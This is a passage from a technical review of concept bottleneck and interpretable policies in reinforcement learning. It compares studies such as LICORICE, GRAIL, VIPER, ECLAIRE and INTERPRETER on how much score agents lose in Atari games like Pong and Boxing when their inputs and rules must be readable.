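A list of concepts lets only a small amount of information through to the policy's decision, and every value has to mean something to a person. Agents whose bottleneck values have no named meanings face only the limit on information, so comparing them with concept bottleneck agents can help show which restriction lowers performance.

Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, put such a bottleneck between the part of the network that processes the input and the part that chooses actions. If z is the list of features that the first part produces, the second part receives only

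h = Bᵀz,

a list of k numbers. B is a random matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, which is why the paper calls this an *orthogonal bottleneck*. The matrix stays fixed during training, but the network can learn to arrange its features so that the important information gets through.

| Tasks | Numbers needed to match an agent without the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| Classic Control, the family of simple tasks that includes CartPole | 2 |
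| MinAtar, simplified versions of Atari games | 1 to 3 |
| Five full Atari games | A small number compared with the original 512 features |
| Four simulated robot tasks | A small number compared with the original 256 features |

Todorov and Sabatelli trained every agent with ten random seeds. Agents learned badly or failed when the bottleneck had fewer numbers than required, and adding more than required made little difference. In a test with ten robot-arm tasks at once, a bottleneck of 24 numbers did slightly better than no bottleneck. A policy can evidently work with very few numbers if what they represent is learned freely in training.

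Despite this result, two or three named concepts may not be enough. A number with many decimal places can hold far more information than a yes-or-no answer. The network can also do much of the decision-making before the bottleneck. In a game with two actions, a single number could encode which action to take, but it would be useless as an explanation, and a person would never have listed it as a concept. Todorov and Sabatelli found that the values lay on smooth curves and surfaces, but the individual numbers did not correspond to meaningful features of the task.

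*Prism* tests a more strictly limited channel. The method trains an ordinary agent, sorts the network's features into 64 clusters, and then trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster, which is as much information as six yes-or-no answers. In Go on a 7 × 7 board, a PPO agent won 99.1% of its games with this bottleneck and 98.5% without it.

However, the Go opponent was easy to exploit. Every position another agent encountered fell into the same cluster, so its policy always made the same choice, yet it won 98% of its games. A high win rate against this opponent therefore doesn't show that the clusters preserve what a good player needs to know. The evidence that the PPO agent used its clusters is stronger, because its win rate fell from 100% to 52% when the experimenter replaced its moves in one important cluster with random legal ones.

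The same method failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The PPO agent's reward fell from 15.1 per life to 0.3, the same as random play, and another agent's fell from 9.8 to 0.5. According to *Prism*, frames with similar features ended up in the same cluster even when the ball was moving in different directions and the paddle needed to do opposite things. In terms of state abstraction, the clusters had a large ε. The clusters had no names, so human vocabulary did not cause this loss. The ball's position and velocity are easy to name, and a policy that received them would not have had this particular problem.

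In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play cooperative games, including StarCraft battles. The agents estimate the value of each action only from concepts the network learned on its own. The paper reports competitive performance, but the agents also received an extra reward for exploring and combined information from the whole team, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

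These studies show that a narrow bottleneck can reduce an agent's return very little when it carries the information the task needs, and severely when it doesn't. They don't show how much return an agent loses because its concepts have to make sense to people. Measuring that would require comparing two agents on the same task whose bottlenecks have the same number of values at the same precision, one using named concepts and the other using whatever values training produced.

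## How much is lost when the concepts must be learned from pixels?

Even when the concepts cover everything a task needs, a policy can lose return because its network misreads their values from the screen. This loss is the prediction difference. In five small tasks, Ye and colleagues nearly eliminated it with at most 5,000 labels per task. This required accurate labels, and when the vision-language model GPT-4o supplied them, the policies reached less than a quarter of the maximum reward in three of the five tasks.

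### Why games are harder to label than photographs

An image classifier learns its concepts from a fixed set of images, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own images by acting, and these change as it improves. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls, so its early frames show mostly serves and lost points. A good agent plays long rallies in which the ball arrives at angles and heights that were rare in the early frames. Similarly, in a grid world where the agent must unlock a door, few early frames show the door open. A concept predictor can therefore fit all the labels it has and still fail when the policy starts to succeed.

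Successive frames are also nearly identical. A Pong ball that moves 4 pixels sideways per step takes about 31 steps to travel from one paddle to the other, so someone who labelled 300 consecutive frames would be describing only about ten crossings.

An agent can avoid both problems if a simulator supplies the true concept values at every training step, as in the unlimited baseline of Ye and colleagues. That baseline used between 1 and 15 million labels, depending on the task. At 30 seconds per frame, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to provide even 1 million labels, but about 42 hours to provide 5,000.

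### How LICORICE spends its labels

The algorithm that Ye and colleagues propose, LICORICE, spreads a small label budget over several rounds of training. Each round has four steps.

1. The current policy plays, and the program stores a random fraction of the states it visits.
2. Several concept predictors learn from the labels collected so far. The program requests new labels for the stored states on which they disagree most, and repeats this until it has used the round's budget.
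3. The policy's own concept predictor learns from all the labels.
4. The program freezes the concept predictor, and PPO trains the action selector on its outputs.

Alternating between learning concepts and training the policy keeps the labels relevant as the states change, because each round takes its labels from states the latest policy reaches. Storing only a random sample of states reduces repetition. If the program keeps each state with probability 0.02, for example, the stored states are on average 50 steps apart, which is longer than the ball takes to cross the court in Pong.

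Disagreement among the ensemble of predictors determines which stored states to label. For a numerical concept, disagreement can be measured as the variance of the predictions. Suppose that five predictors put the ball's height in one frame at 80, 81, 80, 79 and 80 pixels, and in another at 60, 95, 72, 110 and 83. The variances are 0.4 and about 304, so labeling the second frame should improve the predictors much more. However, if all five make the same mistake about a frame, the variance is low and gives no reason to label it.

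Freezing the predictor in the last step also limits leakage, because PPO can't adjust the concept values.

The five tasks were CartPole played from images, two grid worlds (one with a locked door and one with moving obstacles), Boxing and Pong. The budget was 300 to 500 labels in each of the first three, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. Ye and colleagues also tested the method with individual components removed, but not in Pong, so it is least clear which component matters in the task that took the most labels.

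### What "at no cost to performance" compares

Ye and colleagues write that LICORICE achieves this reduction in labels "at no cost to performance". They are comparing it with the PPO agent that receives the true concept values, so an agent trained from pixels might still score higher.

Published scores for pixel agents give a rough idea of the missing comparison.

| Agent | Input | Boxing | Pong |
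|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent of Ye and colleagues | True concepts | 86.1 | 21.0 |
| PPO-v5 of Delfosse and colleagues | Pixels | 90.3 | 16.4 |
| PPO-v4 of Delfosse and colleagues | Pixels | 99.5 | 20.9 |
| Original PPO agents (2017) | Pixels | 94.6 | 20.7 |

In Pong, the reference agent wins every game 21–0. No pixel agent could beat that score, so a policy that matches it loses no performance compared with any baseline.

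In Boxing, a policy that reached 100% of the reference agent's score would still score 4 to 13 points less than the pixel agents, so that target is easier to reach than the percentage suggests. The agents come from separate studies, and differences in software or training could account for some of the gap. But using concepts doesn't seem to limit scores to 86, since the unguided SCoBots of Delfosse and colleagues averaged 97.1 in the same game. The reference agent may have had a less useful list of concepts, or it may have learned less well from its list.

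LICORICE therefore gives good evidence only that the prediction difference can be small in simple tasks when the labels are accurate.

### Which errors matter

A policy can have a low average concept error and still earn a low return, because the average counts harmless and harmful errors equally. In Pong, a 10-pixel error in the ball's height is harmless while the ball is flying away from the agent, but it can lose the point as the ball reaches the agent's 16-pixel paddle.

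A worst-case proof by Raman and colleagues rules out any guarantee about the abstraction error ε that rests only on the concept predictors' average accuracy. The proof lets an adversary choose the states in which each predictor is wrong. Even if the predictors are almost always right, the adversary can take the two states whose action values differ most and change the predictions so that both have the same concept values, which makes ε as large as it can be. Raman and colleagues conclude that the resulting policy performs poorly, but a large ε doesn't always reduce return, and no adversary chooses the mistakes of real predictors.

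Delfosse and colleagues tested milder errors by training SCoBots with neural action selectors on deliberately corrupted object lists. Each object had a 5% chance of going undetected, and every position had random noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. They based these levels on the measured performance of a real object detector. Scores fell noticeably only in Kangaroo.

It is surprising that the Pong agents still played about as well as before. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, subtracting two successive positions gives a velocity with an error of about 4.2 pixels per step (3 × √2), which is as large as the velocity of a ball moving 4 pixels per step on each axis. The agents may have managed mainly by keeping the paddle level with the ball, which requires little information about velocity.

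Scores in Kangaroo may have dropped because the game has so many objects. If each object is missed independently 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is missing from a frame is 14% with three objects and 60% with the 18 that OCAtari lists for one frame of Kangaroo. When the nearest monkey is missed, the next monkey also moves into its slot, so one miss can change many values at once. Climbing is also difficult because a few pixels can determine whether the kangaroo is in line with a ladder. Seaquest has many objects too, but its agents scored so far below the human reference that their scores could not drop much.

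Because the agents trained with the noise, they could learn not to rely on any single reading. An agent that learned from clean lists and met the noise only later could do much worse, as the tag-playing robots did when their concept predictors moved from simulation to the real world. Random noise is also easier to handle than systematic error. An agent can average out position errors of 3 pixels up in one frame and 3 pixels down in the next, but it can't average out the errors of a detector that regularly mistakes one object for another. Delfosse and colleagues mention that replacing OCAtari with an unsupervised detector at test time lowers performance. They suggest adding Kalman filters, which combine each noisy measurement with a prediction based on the object's earlier motion.

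### Can a vision-language model do the labelling?

Ye and colleagues also tried replacing human labels with concept values that GPT-4o (released in 2024) read from the images. Policies trained on these labels reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in the two grid worlds, but less than 25% in CartPole, Boxing and Pong.

The type of concept probably explains much of this difference. In a grid world, the model has to name the square an object occupies or say whether a door is open. The other three tasks depend on precise positions and on motion. A model that can describe a picture of Pong correctly may still misjudge the ball's height by more than the length of the paddle. These results are from 2024, and vision-language models have improved greatly since.

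Later work makes the annotator's task easier by not asking for exact numbers. *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026) used vision-language models to answer questions about the racing game Trackmania. Each prompt contained five consecutive frames, captured at 20 per second, so that the models could judge motion. Neighbouring sequences overlapped by one frame, and interpolating between the answers gave a continuous signal for a whole clip.

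The study also corrects the answers with a small set of human labels. If a_k(t) is the probability that the model gives for question k at time t, the corrected answer to question j is

a′_j(t) = Σ_k w_kj·a_k(t) + b_j.

The weights w and the constant b come from fitting this formula to the human labels. Because the sum includes the answers to all the questions, one answer can help correct another. If the model often fails to detect that a car has left the road but reliably detects when the car touches a wall, the answer about the wall can improve the one about the road. But the formula can't recover information that is missing from all the answers.

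Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, used GPT-5.1 to label images for a robot arm that stores fruit, heats bread and prepares drinks. A language model first proposed concepts for each task, such as whether an object is inside a container. GPT-5.1 then answered yes or no for every concept in every training image. A small concept layer learned to reproduce those answers from the output of a fixed image encoder, and a decision tree used the layer's values to choose the next skill. The robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 after training.

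The tree in Wen and colleagues' system can use concept values from the previous step as well as the current one, so it can capture changes over time. The system had the highest overall completion rates of the methods they compared on four real tasks. One baseline, a vision-language model, picked skills directly from the images and a task description. It was not an end-to-end agent trained on the same data, so its lower score doesn't measure how much the bottleneck reduces performance.

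Labelling is hard in reinforcement learning because the annotator must keep up with an improving policy. ConceptTree also avoids this problem, since it learns from a fixed set of images in which an expert's choice of skill is already known. Neither this study nor the Trackmania one repeats the LICORICE experiment with a newer model, so it is unknown how much of GPT-4o's loss in Pong and Boxing would remain with one.

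Evidence from image classifiers suggests combining automatic labels with some human ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) concludes that vision-language models were not yet an accurate substitute for good expert annotation. On some datasets, their labels led to more leakage as well as less accurate concepts. The paper recommends, among other things, asking people to label the concepts that the model handles badly. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that a few well-chosen expert labels made concepts substantially more accurate than automatic labels alone. LICORICE can already choose such labels by finding the states on which its predictors disagree.

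### Learning what "left of" means

Even when an agent knows where every object is, someone has to define when a relation such as "left of" holds, and the right definition depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the ladder is on the same floor. In Seaquest, a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the player must compare their position with the midpoint between two flags. BlendRL, which combines logical rules with a neural policy, relied on people to write a separate definition for each game.

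Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, replace these definitions with small neural networks that learn from play. Each network receives only the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the scene:

v(Δx/W, Δy/H).

The output is a number from 0 to 1 for the degree to which the relation holds. Rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder" use this number instead of a strict yes or no.

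Reward alone doesn't tie a relation to its name. An agent could swap "left" and "right" throughout and play just as well. To prevent this, a language model writes a short program for the ordinary meaning of each relation. During training, the computer compares this program with the learned network on a grid of 49 × 49 offsets, and the average disagreement becomes a loss, L_align. The total loss is

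L = L_BlendRL + (1 − η·t/T)·c·L_align,

where c sets the strength of the guidance, t is the current training step and T the total number of steps. If η = 1, the guidance fades to zero by the end of training, and if η = 0, it stays constant.

An agent can't determine whether a rule is useful until it has learned the concepts in the rule, but it learns those concepts only by following the rule. Shindo and colleagues therefore train in two stages. For the first 10 million steps, they remove all enemies, switch off the neural policy, fix the weights of the rules and reward only major achievements, such as reaching the joey. They then freeze the learned concepts, bring the enemies back and train a new neural policy for 60 million steps.

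The scores from the first stage are averages over three training runs.

| Agent in the simplified games | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| PPO from pixels | 1,045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 |
| Hand-written relations | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 |
| GPT-4o's relations, unchanged | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 |
| Claude's relations, unchanged | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 |
| Learned relations, no guidance | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 |
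| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 |

In Kangaroo, GRAIL nearly matched the hand-written relations, while the language models' own definitions and learning without guidance both failed. In Seaquest, learning without guidance did about as well as GRAIL, so the guidance there may help keep the names meaningful but have little effect on the score. In Skiing, GRAIL with Claude had the best average, at −5,021. With GPT-4o, the unchanged definitions scored slightly higher than the learned ones (−5,171 against −5,253), though the difference is within the spread between runs.

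The pixel agent is a weak baseline here because rare rewards for major achievements are hard to learn from without rules that already guide the agent towards the goal. Shindo and colleagues also tried four strengths of guidance and reported the best for each game, which slightly favours GRAIL.

Results in the full games were more mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return of the agents compared, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, while BlendRL with hand-written relations reached it 3.48 times. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed a rescue of all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per episode. Return is again a poor guide to whether an agent pursues the intended goal. GRAIL's return in Kangaroo was also well below the 13,525 that PPO from pixels achieved in the 2025 tests, although the training set-ups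 differed.

In GRAIL, concepts trained on reward can also drift from what their names mean. In Kangaroo, performance improved as the learned relations moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of these changes made the concepts more sensible, such as limiting "left of the ladder" to the correct floor. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to apply mainly while the player is still above the flag and has time to steer. That helps the agent, but a person who reads the rule without seeing the learned definition would misunderstand it.

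Other changes were errors. In some runs, "left of the ladder" was true for a ladder on a different floor, and "on the ladder" favoured the top floor wherever the ladder was, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. Shindo and colleagues found that such errors typically arise when the guidance is too weak. They are easy to find because each relation depends on only two numbers, so a person can plot the whole function as a map and see where it is true. The concept values of a jointly trained image network can't be checked so simply.

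GRAIL automates only the definitions of its relations, such as "left of". Language models write the rules, and OCAtari extracts the objects from the console's memory. GRAIL's scores therefore include almost no loss from errors in detecting objects. A version that worked from pixels would also have to learn to locate objects, such as a ladder, on the screen.

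## How much is lost when the decision rule must be readable, and what do the losses add up to?

When a decision tree or a set of rules replaces a neural action selector, the agent can lose almost none of its score or most of it. The loss depends on the list of concepts, the maximum tree size and the accuracy of the object detector. Grandien and colleagues report enough scores to split the total loss from a bottleneck into its three parts. Their best fully rule-based agents scored 2.0 points lower than an end-to-end agent in Pong and 38.5 points lower in Boxing.

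### Named inputs are not enough

The neural selector of a SCoBot receives only named quantities, but it passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A person can see that the ball was 74 pixels above the paddle and that the paddle moved up, but not how one led to the other, because each unit in the first layer combines all the concepts and each unit in the second combines all the units in the first.

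Delfosse and colleagues point to a proof that networks of this type are equivalent to decision trees. Each unit passes on a positive value and otherwise outputs zero, so for any given set of active units, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs. But 128 units could in principle form 2^128 patterns of activity, and each test in the equivalent tree uses a weighted sum of all the concepts. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a short tree that tests one concept at a time. Distillation searches for such a tree, but the tree it finds usually disagrees with the network on some inputs.

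Writing the policy as a formula doesn't solve the problem either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) includes a Pong policy from INSIGHT, a method that expresses Atari policies as polynomials. The policy computes four intermediate values, each a power of a weighted sum of object positions from the last four frames, and combines them into a score for each action. Although every variable has a name, hardly anyone could predict a move by reading the formula.

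### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Delfosse and colleagues distil their selectors with VIPER, an algorithm that works in rounds. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama designed it to produce policies that a computer can check for safety (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, 2018).

1. The trained network plays some episodes, and the program records each state with the action the network chose.
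2. The program draws a training set from these records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. A standard tree-learning algorithm, CART, fits a decision tree to this set.
4. The new tree plays. The program records the states it reaches, labels them with the actions the network would have chosen, and adds them to the collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the program keeps the best tree.

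Step 4 matters because a tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network never visits. A tree trained only on the network's own games would have no examples of how to recover from them.

The weighting in step 2 follows from an exact formula for the lost return. Let V(s) be the return the network expects from state s, and Q(s, a) the return from taking action a first and then following the network. Over an episode of T steps,

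J(network) − J(tree) = T × average of [V(s) − Q(s, tree's action)],

where the average runs over the states that the tree itself visits. A mistake therefore costs V(s) − Q(s, a), and at most V(s) − min Q(s, a), which VIPER uses as the weight of a state. When the Pong ball is flying away, every action leads to about the same return and the weight is near zero. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, a wrong move loses the point and the weight is high. PPO doesn't learn action values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

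In Pong, Bastani and colleagues started with a DQN agent that won every game 21–0 and distilled it into decision trees. The trees' inputs were the ball's position and velocity and the motion of the agent's paddle. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, with and without the weighting.

| Score in Pong | VIPER | Same method without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
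| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The performance lost to readability depends on the size of the tree. The loss is zero with 769 nodes, one point with 127 and 21 points with 31. Other tasks need much smaller or much larger trees. Three nodes were enough for a perfect score in a version of CartPole, while a tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored 4% less than its network.

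Some of the loss may come from the learning algorithm rather than the tree format. CART picks one split at a time and never revises it, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. The advantage of weighting is also uncertain. In Atari Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of equal size did about equally well with and without it, perhaps because the log probabilities of their PPO network were a poor substitute for action values.

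### How ECLAIRE extracts if-then rules

Grandien and colleagues instead used ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*. Unlike VIPER, which uses only the network's outputs, ECLAIRE also uses its hidden layers. It repeats three steps for each hidden layer.

1. It runs many examples through the network and learns rules that predict the final answer from the activity of the layer, such as "if unit 12 is above 0.3 and unit 40 is below 1.1, then move up".
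2. For each of these rules, it marks the examples that meet the condition and learns a second set of rules that predicts the marks from the network's inputs.
3. It attaches the original answer to the new conditions, which gives rules such as "if the vertical distance is above 72 and the ball's x is above 90, then move up".

The rules from all the layers go into one pool. When several apply at once and conflict, the original method takes a majority vote, while Grandien and colleagues use the rule with the highest confidence.

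On classification tasks, ECLAIRE's rules often agreed closely with the network, but there could be many of them. In one breast cancer task, an average of 48 rules agreed with the network on 95% of cases. A particle physics task took almost 1,500 rules. On a letter-recognition task with 26 classes, about 1,200 rules agreed with the network only 56% of the time. In a game, even 95% agreement would mean that the rules and the network chose different moves one time in twenty, and the effect on the score would depend on when those moves came.

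ECLAIRE also lacks VIPER's repeated rounds of play, in which the extracted policy plays and the original network corrects its actions. Grandien and colleagues instead gave ECLAIRE 50,000 examples from the network's own games, with a random action a quarter of the time to add variety. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) later compared imitation methods on control tasks and simulated robots in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, and found that imitation without such corrections worked clearly worse. Part of the loss that Grandien and colleagues measured could therefore come from how they collected the examples.

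### Why trees need relations more than networks do

To test how much SCoBots depend on relational concepts, Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation extractor and left only object properties. The neural selectors got noticeably worse in one of the nine games, Seaquest, and the decision trees did in six. The researchers explain that a network, unlike a tree, can recompute the relations internally.

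The Seaquest result is puzzling because the published concept list for guided agents in that game contains no relations to remove. The test may have used a different list, or the change may reflect differences between training runs.

In Pong, a decision tree that has only the heights of the ball and paddle can still approximate the test of whether the ball is above the paddle. It has to divide the range of paddle heights into bands and use a different ball-height threshold in each, which turns a diagonal boundary into a staircase.

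The court is 156 pixels tall, so ten bands put the boundary within about 8 pixels of the right place. This takes 19 comparisons, 9 to find the band and one in each band to check the ball's position. Getting within 2 pixels takes 39 bands and 77 comparisons. A rule that also depends on whether the ball is more than 72 pixels above the paddle needs a second set of bands.

INTERPRETER, a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues, distills PPO networks into decision trees written as short Python programs. The trees can test single input values or the difference between any two. With at most 64 nodes, they matched or beat the networks they imitated in six of eight Atari games, while trees that tested only single values did much worse.

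But the VIPER tree that won every Pong game had no distances among its inputs. A tree with hundreds of nodes can therefore do without relations like these, and including them mainly makes the tree smaller.

Allowing differences between input values makes the search much larger. Seaquest has 172 input values, which form 14,706 pairs, and the computer ran out of memory. INTERPRETER first discards values that never change, such as the position of a fixed object, which leaves 54 values and 1,431 pairs.

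### A full pipeline in Pong and Boxing

Grandien and colleagues replaced the memory reads of earlier SCoBots with a detector called SPACE, which learns without labels by reconstructing each frame from a background and a set of boxed objects. They trained it on about 2,000 short clips of random play, and extra training on motion helped it locate moving objects. The detector sometimes missed the ball in Pong and mistook many trees for the player in Skiing, but they tested complete agents only in Pong and Boxing.

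They also varied the list of concepts and the number of hidden layers in the neural selector. The list was either the full set or the shorter set that Delfosse and colleagues had chosen for guided agents. The scores are averages over five episodes, with the standard deviation across episodes.

| Pong | Full list, 2 layers | Full list, 1 layer | Short list, 2 layers | Short list, 1 layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
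| Network, true objects | 17.4 ± 1.6 | 17.0 ± 2.3 | 19.0 ± 1.9 | 14.6 ± 1.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 4.8 ± 5.7 | −15.8 ± 3.1 | 15.0 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 2.4 |
| Network, detected objects | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 16.8 ± 2.3 | −1.0 ± 6.6 |
| Rules, detected objects | −7.6 ± 9.2 | −3.2 ± 6.3 | 14.4 ± 2.6 | −3.8 ± 3.4 |

| Boxing | Full list, 2 layers | Full list, 1 layer | Short list, 2 layers | Short list, 1 layer |
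|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, true objects | 93.0 ± 3.9 | 97.0 ± 2.5 | 78.8 ± 4.7 | 47.4 ± 10.1 |
| Rules, true objects | 91.2 ± 7.7 | 77.4 ± 14.3 | 67.2 ± 6.7 | 46.0 ± 5.7 |
| Network, detected objects | 65.0 ± 11.3 | 56.8 ± 4.4 | 39.8 ± 12.9 | 38.4 ± 9.3 |
| Rules, detected objects | 51.8 ± 8.2 | 9.2 ± 11.5 | 37.8 ± 16.8 | 38.2 ± 6.0 |

For comparison, Grandien and colleagues list the scores of the end-to-end PPO agents of Delfosse and colleagues, 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing.

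In Boxing, guided SCoBots scored 69.0, while unguided ones scored 97.1. With true objects and two layers, switching to the short list lowered the network's score from 93.0 to 78.8, and distilling that network into rules lowered it further to 67.2. Both the missing motion concepts and distillation could have contributed to the gap between guided and unguided SCoBots.

### Adding up the three parts

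We now have all four scores needed for the split defined at the start, measured on the same games. In Pong, with the short list and two layers, the scores are 16.4 with pixels, 19.0 with true concepts, 16.8 with detected concepts and 14.4 with rules. In Boxing, with the full list and two layers, they are 90.3, 93.0, 65.0 and 51.8, in the same order. The next table gives the differences for these two agents and the other six, with losses shown as positive numbers.

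| Game and agent | Concept-set difference | Prediction difference | Readability difference | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pong, short list, 2 layers** | −2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | **2.0** |
| Pong, short list, 1 layer | 1.8 | 15.6 | 2.8 | 20.2 |
| Pong, full list, 2 layers | −1.0 | 0.6 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| Pong, full list, 1 layer | −0.6 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 19.6 |
| **Boxing, full list, 2 layers** | −2.7 | 28.0 | 13.2 | **38.5** |
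| Boxing, full list, 1 layer | −6.7 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 81.1 |
| Boxing, short list, 2 layers | 11.5 | 39.0 | 2.0 | 52.5 |
| Boxing, short list, 1 layer | 42.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 52.1 |

For the best agent in each game (in bold), using named concepts did not lower the score when their values were correct. In Pong, detection and rules together lowered the score by 4.6 points, more than the 2.6 points gained from concepts. In Boxing, detection alone lowered it by 28.0 points. The net loss is about 5% of the gap between random play and the pixel agent in Pong, and about 43% in Boxing.

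The other rows show how much the result depends on the design. With the full list of concepts in Pong, the detector barely reduced performance, but the rules made a good player lose on average. With the short list, the rules lowered the score by only 2.4 points, probably because ECLAIRE had fewer irrelevant concepts to choose from. In Boxing, the short list also made the rules match the network more closely, but that network was already much worse.

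The detector's share of the loss also depends on the order in which the steps are counted. In Boxing with the full list, replacing the two-layer network with rules lowered the score by only 1.8 points with true objects, but by 13.2 with detected objects. Counting the rules first therefore raises the detector's share from 28.0 to 39.4 points. Imperfect detection evidently made the policy harder to express as rules, so neither component is solely responsible for the extra loss.

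The small differences could be due to chance. With five episodes per score, the detection and readability losses of the best Pong agent are each only about one and a half standard errors from zero, while the 28.0-point difference in Boxing is about five. These standard errors reflect variation between episodes but not between training runs, because each network was trained only once. In one case, rules working from detected objects beat rules working from true ones by 12.6 points, which detector errors would not be expected to cause. Choosing the best of four agents after seeing the scores also makes the total losses look smaller.

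The pixel scores are a further problem because they come from a different study, with three training runs and twice as many frames. They are also the low PPO-v5 scores. Using the PPO-v4 scores of 20.9 and 99.5, from an easier version of the games, would raise the totals to 6.5 in Pong and 47.7 in Boxing. All of the increase would be in the concept-set difference. Detection would still be the largest loss for the best Boxing agent.

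### What small trees and programs can play

Short policies can play Pong well. Kohler and colleagues print an INTERPRETER program that uses only seven comparisons and scores 15.5, 0.9 points below PPO-v5. In the table, "gap" is the paddle's y minus the ball's y, so a negative gap means the paddle is above the ball. The program uses rescaled coordinates, not pixels.

| Situation | Move |
|---|---|
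| Gap at most −0.59, ball far to the left | Up |
| Gap at most −0.59, ball elsewhere | Down if the gap is at most −0.81, otherwise stay |
| Gap above −0.59, ball in the left half | Down if the opponent's y is at most 0.25, otherwise up |
| Gap above −0.59, ball in the right half | Up if the ball's x minus its y is above −0.20 and the gap is above −0.43, otherwise stay |

None of the comparisons uses the ball's velocity. The program reads true object positions, so its score includes no loss from detection.

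Larger games are harder for readable policies. Kohler and colleagues (2025) distilled DQN agents for four Atari games into linear formulas, small networks and two kinds of tree. Some small policies reached 14 points in Pong, the study's threshold for solving the game, but none reached 2,000 in Seaquest, where a state consists of 180 numbers. On average across the four games, the distilled policies did worse than the original agents, although trees tended to do better than small networks.

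These results are compatible with INTERPRETER's success in most of its eight games, because a weak teacher is easy to match. PPO agents, for example, often score below 2,000 in Seaquest. INTERPRETER clearly failed in Tennis, where no tree of up to 64 nodes matched its teacher. Players change ends in that game, so the researchers trained a 32-node program for each side of the net and switched between them. Together, the two programs outscored a single 64-node program.

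SYMPOL, a 2025 method from Marton and colleagues, instead trains a tree directly on reward, with no network to imitate. They measure readability by the number of nodes in the tree. Kohler and colleagues criticise this measure because a person following one decision reads only one path through the tree.

### Could a person follow the rules?

Following one decision is much easier than understanding a whole policy. The trees that Bastani and colleagues trained for Pong were at most 16 levels deep, so a person could trace any move through 16 comparisons or fewer, even in the tree with 769 nodes. Understanding that whole policy would mean reading 384 comparisons and working out how they fit together.

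Kohler and colleagues (2025) measure separately how hard it is to follow one decision and how hard it is to read the whole policy. They write each policy as plain Python with every operation spelled out, then use the time the computer needs to compute one action as a proxy for the first and file size as a proxy for the second. Trees were more readable than neural networks by computation time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree by file size. No people took part, so both measures are indirect.

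Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that the rule sets in the three-part split lack interpretability, because there are many rules with long conditions and several can apply at once with conflicting answers. They used ECLAIRE's default settings and did not tune it for simpler rules. The readability difference of 2.4 points in Pong therefore measures only the performance lost by converting the network to rules. The loss might have been larger with a shorter rule set that a person could readily understand.

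Short rules can also be obscure. In the Pong program, moving down when the paddle is well above the ball makes sense, but it is unclear why the paddle should move further up when the ball is far to the left. Subtracting the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position has no obvious meaning either. A Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. Each value has a name, but their difference isn't a concept a person would use.

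INTERPRETER's program for fertilising maize is also harder to understand than the expert policy it imitates, although it has only five comparisons. The expert policy is to apply set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program reproduces these decisions perfectly in simulation, but it does so by subtracting the number of days, the weight of the grain and other quantities from the amount of nitrogen.

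Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies, including INTERPRETER's program, INSIGHT's polynomials and a SCoBots rule set. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. But the researchers told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and did not check whether they had understood them. The ratings therefore show only which policy looked easiest to follow. Asking participants to predict the paddle's next move in new situations would have tested their understanding.

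## Do concept bottlenecks expose shortcuts?

A readable policy may be worth some loss of return if it lets people notice faults that don't show in the score. The main example comes from Pong, where a SCoBots decision tree led Delfosse and colleagues to a previously unreported shortcut in which the agent positioned its paddle based on the opponent's. The tree revealed the shortcut but did not prevent it, and researchers found a similar fault in another game without using a bottleneck.

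### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The unguided Pong agent's average score of about 17 points gave no sign of a problem, but its tree did. The rule for moving up, shown earlier, depends partly on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay, so an agent can place its paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

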